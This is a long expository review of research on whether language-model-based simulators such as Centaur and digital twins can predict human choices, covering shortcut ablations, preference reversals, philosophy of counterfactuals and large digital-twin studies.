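Centaur could use a different shortcut, because its input includes the participant's earlier choices. If people tend to repeat or alternate key presses, a network can predict the next press from the previous ones without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur outperformed the specialized cognitive models even when the prompt contained no task, and that it underperformed on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

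Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test at Zhejiang University on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw, pressed and won. In another, they replaced the instructions with an instruction to output the letter J at every response, whatever else the text contained. In the third, they deleted everything except the sequence of key presses. They scored Centaur by the likelihood it gave to people's actual choices, so following the instruction to output J would have given it a poor score.

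Centaur beat the specialized models on all four tasks both when the instructions were removed and when they were replaced with false ones. Given only the key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding compared the models by likelihood, which measured agreement with the participants' choices, whether or not those choices were right. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* described the false instruction as a request to choose option A and reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers, although the study did not report how often its answers were correct.

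Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their results support the second claim better than the first. Centaur predicted best with the full prompt on every task, so it was using some of the information removed in the other conditions. A good predictor should also disregard the instruction to output J, because the rest of the transcript shows a participant who often pressed something else. Deleting the instructions is a weak test too, since the record of choices and rewards reveals much of the task. The condition with only key presses is stronger evidence, because on two tasks the sequence of presses was enough for Centaur to beat models designed for those tasks.

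Even so, that order may reflect something about the person. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) points out that people may repeat a choice because it paid off, because they tend to repeat themselves whatever the outcome, or both. It is legitimate to use a habit of repeating to predict the fiftieth choice in a long session, but the habit doesn't help predict most hypothetical choices. For example, a nurse asked whether she would move for 20% more pay has no run of earlier answers to that question.

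Oh and Gobet's test with placeholders counts against the shortcut explanation. They also shuffled the order of a participant's earlier trials before their smaller models made a prediction. Shuffling made no real difference in an experiment where the trials were independent of each other, but it did in one where earlier responses determined which trial came next. A model that merely continued runs of key presses should have predicted less accurately in both. These results come from only two experiments on other networks, so they do not settle how Centaur makes its predictions. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took no part in either study, told Live Science that tests on four tasks do not refute the wider programme but shift the burden of proof.

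### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole run

In the usual test, if Centaur wrongly predicts a participant's tenth choice, the researchers put the participant's actual choice into the prompt before asking for the eleventh. In a generative test, Centaur continues from its own choices, so its errors are not corrected. *S1CogBench* (2026), a set of cognitive experiments for testing decision models, therefore treats the two tests as separate conditions.

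A very poor model can pass the first test. Suppose that one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that these odds swap after 50 trials. A participant picks the first option 55 times, notices the change, and picks the second for the remaining 45 trials. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same rule made the choices itself, starting with the first option, it would pick that option in all 100 trials, even after the odds swapped.

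In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur this task and two others. With the swapped odds, Centaur predicted individual choices better than Llama did, but when each model played alone, Llama's switch to the better option was closer to the expected pattern. In some runs Centaur stayed with the first option to the end, and in others it went back and forth between the two as if at random. The comparison data for this task came not from people but from a standard learning model, which estimates each option's value and moves that estimate part of the way towards every new reward. The result is therefore more direct evidence that Centaur failed to adapt to rewards than that it differed from human participants.

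Their second task did use human data. Participants made four choices that the experimenters dictated and then either one or six free choices between the same two options. People with six free choices try the less promising option more often at first than people with one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted participants' individual choices about as well as the specialized model. But when Centaur made the choices itself, it did not show this effect, and its choices did not improve over the six trials as people's did. Binz and colleagues had reported human levels of exploration when Centaur played a two-option reward task alone, so the conclusion may depend on which statistics researchers compare.

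The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, work out the current rule from feedback, and adjust when it changes without warning. On this task, the specialized model was better at both predicting people's choices and producing behaviour like theirs. Centaur made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

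Simulating how a person would act over several steps in a new situation requires the generative kind of success, because the model's errors can build up when there are no real choices to correct it along the way. Errors cannot build up in a single hypothetical choice, but the swapped odds expose a problem that affects single choices too. Habit and learning from reward predict the same behaviour until the odds change, so a model can do well for 50 trials without having learned which of them drives the participant.

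### Whether prediction is explanation

Some critics would object to Centaur even if its runs looked perfectly human. *Not Even Wrong* argues that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, and that Centaur proposes none. It compares Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two computer models of the mind that specify how memory and learning work. Those models rule out some behaviour, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, or people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. According to the paper, a network like Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern, because it can fit almost any data with some statistical regularity. Psychologists could then learn from its success with real people that human behaviour is regular, but not why it has those particular regularities.

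This argument applies more to the kind of network than to the trained one. After training, Centaur predicted people much better than it predicted an artificial agent in the economic games of the previous section. *Not Even Wrong* points out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data, which suggests that it could memorize them. But training adjusted only about ten parameters per choice, and the test participants were new, so memorizing individual choices cannot explain the score. The central point still holds, because the same network would have learned the opposite pattern just as readily.

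Bowers and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They write that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions because it lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. Such failures also matter to someone who wants only predictions, because people's limits on memory and speed apply in every situation, and a network that has learned only the usual effects of those limits may not reproduce them in an unusual one.

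*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group as *Not Even Wrong*, disputes that Centaur is general at all. It imagines an infallible judge who compares what Centaur does in each of its 160 experiments. In all 12,720 possible pairs, the judge finds the same task, which is to read the beginning of a story about a participant and continue it. The paper accepts that Centaur may keep getting better at finishing such stories. For prediction, the more serious difficulty is that the story may leave out what drove the behaviour. In a go/no-go task, people have to press a key quickly at one signal and hold back at another, whereas Centaur reads a written record of what happened. *Not Even Wrong* notes that nobody had given the written version to human participants, so people and Centaur had never done quite the same experiment.

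*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* bases the objection on the difference between function and structure. An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but studying the aeroplane does not explain how the bird does it. The paper calls the inference from matching outputs to a shared mechanism the "ascription fallacy", and supports the warning with an experiment on the two-step task, in which a first choice makes one of two later choices more likely. Other language models, with no special training on the task, were given written information about its structure. They came close to Centaur's fit to human choices, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without fine-tuning also matched brain scans to a high degree. The behavioural result covers only one task, and a non-significant difference does not establish equality, but it shows that a model can score well on that task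 without whatever Centaur learned from ten million human choices.

### Using an imperfect model to find a better theory

Several of the researchers who developed Centaur have since replied by using it. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), one of whom also co-wrote the study of Centaur's unaided runs, concede that the model departs from human behaviour in places. They asked whether a theory developed entirely on its simulated choices would still hold for people.

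The choices were between two products, each with up to five numerical ratings of differing reliability. The search began with two simple rules as its theories. Take-The-Best selects the product that is ahead on the most reliable rating on which the two differ, and Tallying selects the product that is ahead on more ratings. In each of 25 cycles, a language model designed experiments for which the two current theories made different predictions, Centaur supplied the choices, and another language model judged which theory had done better. The program then rewrote the theory that had done worse.

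In one of the two final theories, a relatively large difference on a single rating decides the choice, starting with the most reliable rating, and a weighted sum is used if no difference is large enough. On ten experiments with human participants, this theory's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for Take-The-Best and 0.161 for Tallying, the two starting rules. Theories that the same program had developed using those ten experiments reached 0.018. Coming close to these theories is a stronger result than beating the starting rules, which was easy because both ignore how large the differences are.

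Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator can be less accurate for a search of this kind than for prediction. Centaur's choices only had to favour the better theory, so errors that affected both theories equally did not matter. They add that the task suited Centaur because it resembled one in the training data, participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last, so the faults in Centaur's long runs could not appear. They recommend switching to human participants once the competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments become less like Centaur's training data.

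### When a wrong mechanism gives a wrong prediction

A hospital manager who wants to know how many nurses would accept an offer may not care how the model works. Some critics, including Namazova and colleagues, accept this. They say a simulated participant could be useful in the same way as AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. They object that Centaur's behaviour is wrong, whatever its mechanism.

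The manager's position is sound as long as things that went together in the training data still go together in the new situation. Suppose a model based on habit and a model based on reward make the same prediction in 98% of test situations. Their accuracies can differ by at most two percentage points, so an ordinary test will hardly separate them. They disagree in the other 2% of situations, and a user who asks about one of those may get the wrong answer every time. Hypothetical questions are often about situations like these, because people ask them to find out what would happen if something that normally stays the same changed.

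Someone who relies on prediction alone therefore has to judge whether the new situation resembles the old ones in the features that the network uses. For a network like Centaur, nobody has a list of those features. Knowing the mechanism would help even a user who has no interest in explaining the mind. Without that knowledge, the user can test the network in the new situation and remove parts of its input to see what it depends on.

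Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur on software developers reading code, a task far from the simple experiments in its training data. They collected nine published studies in which participants worked out what a short program would output, rated its readability or looked for errors. Centaur's negative log-likelihood was 1.63, against 1.85 for Llama, which means the typical probability of a participant's actual response was 20% under Centaur and 16% under Llama. Centaur was significantly better in seven of the nine studies, although the overall effect size was only 0.17.

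Centaur's advantage over Llama did not come from continuing a participant's earlier answers. When Lehmen and colleagues removed those answers, the effect size rose to 0.43, because Llama had depended on them more than Centaur had. Removing the code or the task description reduced the effect size to about 0.13, which suggests that Centaur made better use of both. But Centaur's lead also grew sharply when they removed the earlier answers, the code and the task description together. Most of the responses in six of the studies were single characters, as in many psychological experiments, and Centaur predicted an answer of that form without any information about the question. Part of its advantage therefore came from predicting the format of an answer, which does not help predict which answer a developer will give.

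Three of the studies used "atoms of confusion", small patterns of code that people tend to misread. To predict people's responses to these, a model has to anticipate their mistakes as well as work out what the program does. In these studies, Llama made better use of the code than Centaur did. Centaur predicted people better in one study, had no significant advantage in another, and was slightly worse in the third. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that Centaur's training data may not cover the kind of thinking that these patterns provoke.

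## The view that there is often no definite choice to predict

On the third view, there is often no definite fact about what a person would choose in a hypothetical situation. Both sides in the dispute over Centaur assume that there is one, which a model gets either right or wrong. Psychologists argue for the third view from experiments in which people answer the same question differently on different occasions, or when its form changes. Philosophers argue for it from the meaning of "would have". Neither argument depends on the other, because people might work out their preferences on the spot by a process that always gives the same result, and people with lifelong preferences might still have some chance of acting against them.

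### The same gamble on different days

In 1949, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee set out to measure how much small sums of money were worth to particular people, and they published the results in 1951. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) reports that nine Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard completed the experiment over about four months. Participants received a dollar at the start of each session and could accept or refuse a series of bets. In a typical bet, they rolled five dice and won a stated sum if they beat a given poker hand, but lost five cents otherwise. The experimenters made the same offers repeatedly.

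A participant who had a fixed value for every sum and always took the better option would refuse a bet when the prize was below a certain amount and accept it when the prize was above that amount. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2018) reproduces a graph of one participant's answers that shows no such sharp switch. He accepted the bet more often as the prize grew, and over a range of prizes he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same offer. Mosteller and Nogee treated the prize at which a person accepted the bet half the time as the point of indifference. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they concluded that people are less consistent than the standard theory assumes and that preference comes in degrees.

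Later experiments found the same inconsistency. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to choose one gamble from each of 100 pairs on two separate occasions, and Khaw and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the same person does not always make the same choice. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had 155 people make each of 47 choices four times in one session, with one choice paid out for real. Two answers by the same person to the same problem matched 80.7% of the time. An earlier experiment with similar gambles had found 89.8%, but it compared only successive rounds. Spicer and colleagues suspected that the order of the problems might explain some of the changes, because an offer can look better after a run of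 poor ones, but people were no more consistent when the order was the same.

Inconsistent choices do not prove that a person has no preference. A common model gives each option a fixed value v and adds a random error ε, drawn afresh each time. The person chooses option 1 if

v₁ + ε₁ > v₂ + ε₂

Suppose the difference between the values equals one standard deviation of the difference between the errors, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The person then chooses the better option 84% of the time. If they face the same choice twice, their answers match only 73% of the time, although their preference never changes. Khaw and colleagues place the randomness earlier, in the person's rough mental impression of the sums on offer. Their model fitted the choices in their own experiment better than versions of expected utility theory and prospect theory that include random errors. In both accounts,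 the person has a definite aim but may have no definite choice until the error occurs.

If errors hide a stable preference, practice should reduce the errors and reveal it. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, choices became more consistent with repetition, but they increasingly followed simple rules of thumb and did not move closer to the options with the higher expected value or expected utility. Some participants seem to have settled on a way of choosing during the session instead of discovering a preference they already had. A person who adopts a rule to get through 200 small gambles may not use it to make one important decision.

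### Preferences that depend on the question

Random errors cannot easily explain a result that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They paired safer bets with riskier ones that had nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it than for the riskier one.

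Of the 173 students, 127 did the opposite, asking a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A second experiment used buying prices instead. In a third, 14 students made each choice and set each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for real winnings. The table shows how often people favoured the safer bet under each method, and how often those who had chosen it then priced the riskier bet higher.

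| Experiment | Favoured the safer bet when choosing | Favoured it when pricing | Reversed after choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary | 51% | 12% | 83% |
| Buying prices, imaginary | 53% | 39% | 51% |
| Selling prices, real | 57% | 30% | 56% |

Indifference and careless choosing don't seem to explain the students' reversals. In the first experiment, they also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Those who chose the safer bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not. In the third experiment, one student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked him afterwards whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

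Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people arrive at each answer. To set a price, people start with the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the bet's other features, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment varied the sums across 49 pairs of bets, and its results support this explanation. The riskier bet's prize relative to the safer bet's correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses correlated strongly with their choices (0.82) but not with their prices.

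### Defending a choice that one did not make

People may also be mistaken about what they chose a moment ago. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

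Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even counting swaps they reported only in a later interview, they noticed no more than 26%. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces were less alike. Some of the reasons they gave for their choices could only have applied to the photograph they had been handed, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as detailed, confident and emotional as those for unswapped ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the later interviews confirmed participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

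This effect, which Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness, is weaker evidence for the third view than preference reversal is. The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not show that the choice was arbitrary or that the same person would have chosen differently on another day. Some explanations even described the face the participant had originally picked. The experiment does show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their decision. A digital twin built from an interview relies partly on the person's own explanations of their choices.

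Many psychologists conclude from experiments like these that people often construct a preference when asked, instead of recalling one they already have. This is most plausible for unfamiliar or closely balanced options. People already prefer $45 to $44 before anyone asks. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, choices were more consistent when the gambles differed more in expected value.

A constructed preference can still be easy to predict. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the reversals before running their experiments, and a network that received both the bets and the method of asking could learn to do the same. But if no single ranking of the bets lies behind both methods, the network could not recover one from the answers. Suppose a nurse says yes when asked whether she would move for 20% more pay, but names 30% when asked for the smallest rise that would persuade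 her. A model could predict both answers correctly even if there is no fact about which rise is enough.

### Whether "would" or "would not" must be true

The philosophical argument is about claims such as "if the nurse had been offered the post, she would have taken it". Suppose the hospital filled the post without offering it to her. She never decided whether to take it, so no decision of hers can make the claim true. Philosophers have tried to say what else could make it true.

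In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), Robert Stalnaker proposed considering a possible world, meaning a complete way that things could have gone, in which the hospital makes the offer and everything else is as close as possible to what actually happened. The claim is true if she accepts in that world. Stalnaker assumed that there is exactly one closest world. Since she either accepts in it or does not, one of the two claims must be true. If A stands for the offer, B for her acceptance and > for "if it had been that ..., it would have been that ...", this principle, called conditional excluded middle, is

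(A > B) or (A > not-B)

David Lewis rejected it in *Counterfactuals* (1973). He argued that several worlds may be equally close, and that the claim that the nurse would accept is true only if she accepts in all the closest ones. If nobody tossed a fair coin, a world in which someone tosses it and it lands heads seems no closer to the actual world than one in which it lands tails. So for Lewis it is false that the coin would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails, though it might have done either. The same holds for the nurse's decision if nothing about her or her circumstances favours one choice.

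Stalnaker later accepted that nothing may determine which world is closest, but he treated this as a kind of vagueness. On his view, "she would have accepted" is then neither true nor false, because it is true on some ways of choosing the closest world and false on others. "Either she would have accepted or she would not have" is still true, because it is true whichever world is chosen. Ordinary speech partly supports his view, since someone who denies that she would have accepted usually means that she would have refused. Lewis's view fits better with the common thought that "she might have refused" contradicts "she would have accepted".

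The dispute affects how to judge a model that answers only yes or no. In a case of this kind, both answers are false on Lewis's account and neither true nor false on Stalnaker's, so the model has no correct answer on either account.

How close a world is also depends on what the speaker means to keep fixed. If the nurse's father had been well three years ago, she might have had more savings or already have moved away. Someone who asks whether she would have taken the post if he had been well may mean to change only his health on the day of the offer, or also everything his illness caused. The claim that she would have taken it can be true on one reading and false on the other. The sentence alone doesn't determine which reading the user intends, so a model that receives nothing else may use the wrong one.

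### Chance and free choice

Alan Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals Are False*, a widely circulated manuscript, that the problem extends far beyond ties between worlds and finely balanced decisions. Suppose the nurse was very keen to move, but there was still a 1% chance that she would have refused. Then she might have refused, and if she might have refused, it is false that she would have accepted. The argument works for any chance of refusal above zero. If the behaviour of particles is partly a matter of chance, it also applies to almost every ordinary claim about what would have happened, including the claim that a dropped cup would have fallen.

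Many philosophers find that conclusion too extreme and resist it in several ways. Stalnaker takes "she might have refused" to express the speaker's ignorance, in which case it doesn't contradict "she would have accepted". Others hold that a world where something very unlikely happens is less close to ours, or that speakers are right to ignore such events. Hájek can reply that people get by with false claims, such as "the cup would have fallen", because they are close enough to true ones, such as "the cup would very probably have fallen". The objections are also weaker for people than for cups, because a 20% chance that a nurse will refuse is too large to ignore, unlike a one-in-a-trillion chance that a cup will hover.

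Robert Adams reached a similar conclusion about free choices from a theological question. Some theologians have held that God knows what every free person would do in every possible situation. In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977), Adams discussed a biblical story in which David asks whether Saul will besiege the city of Keilah if he stays there. God answers that Saul will. David leaves, and the siege never happens. Adams asked what could have made it true that Saul would have besieged the city. Logic did not require it, and if Saul was free in the relevant sense, no earlier cause made it inevitable. Saul's character and intentions did not guarantee it either, because a free person can act out of character or change their mind. Adams concluded that nothing makes such a claim true.

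The argument has two disputed premises. The first is that every truth needs something to make it true. Alvin Plantinga, who defended the theological doctrine, replied that he was more confident that some claims about undetermined choices are true than that every truth needs something to make it true. The second is that free choices have no determining causes. If the state of the nurse's brain and surroundings fixes her decision, that state and the laws of nature could together make the claim about her true.

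Even if determinism were true, so that each exact situation had only one outcome, a choice model would still have no definite answer to predict. A description such as "a hospital in another city offers her 20% more pay" leaves out how she slept, what she read that morning and many other details. She would accept in some of the exact situations that fit the description and refuse in others.

### Answering with a probability

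The main reply to both arguments is that a model can give a probability instead of naming one choice. If there was a 70% chance that the nurse would accept, then "70%" is the right answer even when "she would" and "she would not" are both false or undetermined. Hájek and Adams both allow that claims about what would probably have happened can be true. Choice models already return probabilities, so the philosophical argument counts mainly against people who read a 70% forecast as "yes". The reply also covers inconsistent choices, because a model that gives 70% has not failed if the person accepts the same bet on seven days out of ten.

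Some researchers have built the variability into the network itself. Georgia Tech's *A New Neural Network Makes Decisions Like a Human Would* (2024) describes RTNet, from the laboratory of the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev. An ordinary trained network always gives the same output for the same input, but RTNet contains a Bayesian neural network whose response to the same image varies slightly each time. A second component adds up the evidence from these responses until one option has enough, then selects that option. RTNet can therefore make different decisions about the same image and take more or less time to reach them.

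The researchers tested RTNet and 60 students on recognizing handwritten digits blurred with visual noise. The network's accuracy, response times and confidence followed patterns similar to the students'. A simpler model could vary its answers by drawing at random from its predicted probabilities, but that draw would not also produce response times and confidence. Digits have correct answers, though, and the students' answers varied because the images were hard to read, so the experiment does not show that a similar network could reproduce how people vary when deciding what they want.

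### What repeated trials can and cannot check

A probability is a useful answer only if someone can check its accuracy. For Mosteller and Nogee's bets, this is possible in principle. If a model predicts that a person has a 70% chance of accepting a certain bet, an experimenter can offer it 100 times and count the acceptances. If the prediction is right, the count would usually fall within about nine of 70, so the test could distinguish 70% from 50% but not reliably from 65%. The test also works only if the person doesn't change between the first offer and the hundredth, and the participants in Spicer and colleagues' study changed after a few repetitions.

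The nurse will get her offer once, and if she accepts, that is consistent with forecasts of 40%, 70% and 95%. The usual solution is to pool many people's decisions and check whether the forecasts are calibrated, but calibration doesn't always determine the probability for one person. Suppose half of nurses have children, and 30% of them accept such offers, compared with 90% of those without children, so that 60% accept overall. One model gives every nurse a 60% probability of accepting, and another gives 30% to those with children and 90% to those without. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but they give a childless nurse very different probabilities.

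The second model is better, as its Brier score would show (0.15 against 0.24, where lower is better). But a third model might also take elderly parents into account and divide the nurses again. If decisions have determining causes, enough detail would push every probability to 0 or 1. In that case, 90% was only the acceptance rate among nurses who share the description the model received, not this nurse's own chance of accepting. If her decision is partly a matter of chance, there may be a true figure for her alone, but we can't learn it from one decision. Pooled tests can show which of two models predicts better across many one-off decisions, which is often all a user needs, but they can't confirm the probability given for any single decision.

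Different wordings raise a problem that more trials would not solve. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the probability that a student favoured the safer bet was 51% when the student chose between bets and 12% when the student set prices. Both figures are right for their own question. Repeating the experiment would make each more precise, but it would not give the probability that a student prefers the safer bet when nobody has specified how to ask. Averaging the two would not give it either, because the average would describe neither kind of response.

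For a future choice, events will determine how the question is put. The hospital will either name a salary or ask the nurse to name one, and a model can include this in its description of the situation. For a hypothetical choice, the researcher has to decide how to put the question, and may do so without noticing. If rephrasing the question moves a model's probability from 80% to 55%, the model may be reacting to words that people would ignore, or people's answers may move just as far. The researcher has to put both versions to people to find out which.

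## Whether a model can tell one person from another

One view is that neural networks can learn human choice, and another is that they do not model the chooser. A middle position is that they can predict what a certain kind of person would choose, but not what a particular person would. For example, a model that gives every childless nurse a 90% chance of accepting a post is making a forecast about a kind of person. If this position is right, a digital twin of one nurse is really a model of women in their thirties who work in hospitals, even if its prompt contains other details about her.

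A model that receives only a few facts about a person cannot tell that person from others who share them, because it has to make the same forecast for all of them. A digital twin might be able to, since it is built from a two-hour interview or a list of 500 answers that fits only one person. If it can't, replacing the interview with a line of demographic facts should hardly reduce accuracy, and the predictions should not show how people with the same demographic facts differ from each other. The two largest tests of this, by Park and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, had different results.

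### Two hours of interview

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans through a survey firm, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant spoke for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer. The interviewer asked about their lives and opinions, using questions from an existing study, the American Voices Project, and follow-up questions generated by a language model. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire, five games for real money and five psychological experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

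The researchers instructed a language model to answer as each participant would. It received one of five kinds of information: demographic facts, a paragraph the participant had written about themselves, the participant's survey answers, the interview transcript, or the survey answers and transcript together. The prompts left out the answers the model had to predict. For personality questions, they also left out every other answer about the same trait. The researchers discarded 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question, which left 150. The first version of the study, in 2024, used GPT-4o. The figures here come from the 2026 version, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

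The last column of the table shows how far each method got from the common-answer baseline towards people's own test-retest agreement.

| Information used | Accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
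| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 79% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

With demographic facts alone, the language model did little better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. With the interview or the survey answers, its accuracy rose half of the way from there to the rate at which people agreed with themselves, so the model was using information about individuals. Randomly deleting 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%, which suggests that what people said mattered much more than how they said it.

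The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the same questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they repeated the training with only demographic facts about each person, accuracy was 62.2%. This second model had learned a great deal about the group from more than 800 people's answers to every question, but it could barely tell one member from another.

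### Facts, attitudes and money

Some of the improvement is on questions that don't involve anything like a choice. The General Social Survey includes questions about marriage, work and housing, which people mention when they describe their lives. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain direct answers to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The next table separates the results by kind of question, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement.

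| Kind of question | Demographic facts | Interview | Survey answers | Both | People two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Political attitudes and votes | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
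| Personality items | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Interviews helped most in predicting facts about a person, and earlier survey answers helped most in predicting attitudes. Even on attitudes, combining the two gave more than twice the agreement that demographic facts did, so the gain does not come only from finding details such as marital status in a transcript.

The researchers also combined the personality items into scores for five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Predicting that everyone would have the average score gave a mean absolute error of 0.65, and the simulations based on demographic facts did no better. Using the interview and survey answers together reduced the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when the participants answered the items again. The correlation across one person's traits rose from 0.73 to 0.86.

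None of this information helped with the games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. The other games were a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot, and the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The five kinds of prompt gave errors between 0.27 and 0.29, so none clearly beat the average. The participants' retest error was 0.21.

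The simulations also ranked people poorly. In the dictator game, for example, the correlation across people was 0.13 with both interview and survey answers, compared with 0.45 for the participants' own retest. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error of any model, 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The middle position is therefore close to the truth for the games, though it may be too generous, because the simulations also misjudged what the average person would do.

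### Nineteen new studies

The second group of tests began with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions in four sessions, including personality and reasoning tests, questions about economic preferences and classic experiments on biased judgment. According to Peng and colleagues, twins built from these answers were 72% accurate on held-out tasks, which was 88% of people's agreement with their own earlier answers, and reproduced about half of the experimental effects. Ahn and colleagues later found that predicting the average answer for everyone scored higher on this kind of evaluation.

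Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the tests with six language models. Overall accuracy differed little between models, ranging from 67.8% to 72.0%. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The number of experimental effects that the twins reproduced varied more, from 5 to 11 out of 16.

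Peng and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies covered topics such as hiring by algorithm, privacy, luxury goods and sharing false news. Some followed published designs, while others used unpublished questions and materials, so a language model could not have read the results. For the main comparison, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 three different amounts of information about each person. The last row of the table is a baseline of random answers.

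| Information used | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Here the hundreds of answers beyond the demographic facts added 0.002 to accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did improve the ranking of people. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions can account for, which was about 2% with demographic facts and 4% with all the answers. (The correlation with no personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the language model responded to the version.)

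Other ways of building the twins did not change the result much. The researchers tried several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the earlier dataset. The highest average correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 set to answer with little randomness. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT.

### Why the two studies disagree

One reason is that Park's team calculated its main correlations within each person and Peng's team across people. But most of the disagreement remains when both are calculated across people. Calculated that way, the interview simulations of Park and colleagues had a correlation of 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers, 0.56 on personality traits and 0.11 in the games. (The first is an estimate for the continuous attitudes assumed to lie behind the answers, and such estimates tend to be higher than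 ordinary correlations.) Peng's twins averaged 0.197 across the 19 new studies, so Park's simulations look much better than the twins on the survey questions and personality traits but somewhat worse in the games.

Most of this difference seems to depend on how closely the personal data relate to the target question. The General Social Survey has several questions about whether abortion should be legal in different circumstances, so a model predicting one answer could read the person's answers to some of the others. But the 500 answers in Twin-2K-500 had little direct connection with whether someone would trust a hiring algorithm. Survey answers greatly improved Park's predictions of political attitudes, while Peng's twins did worse than average on political outcomes, so the topic alone does not explain the difference.

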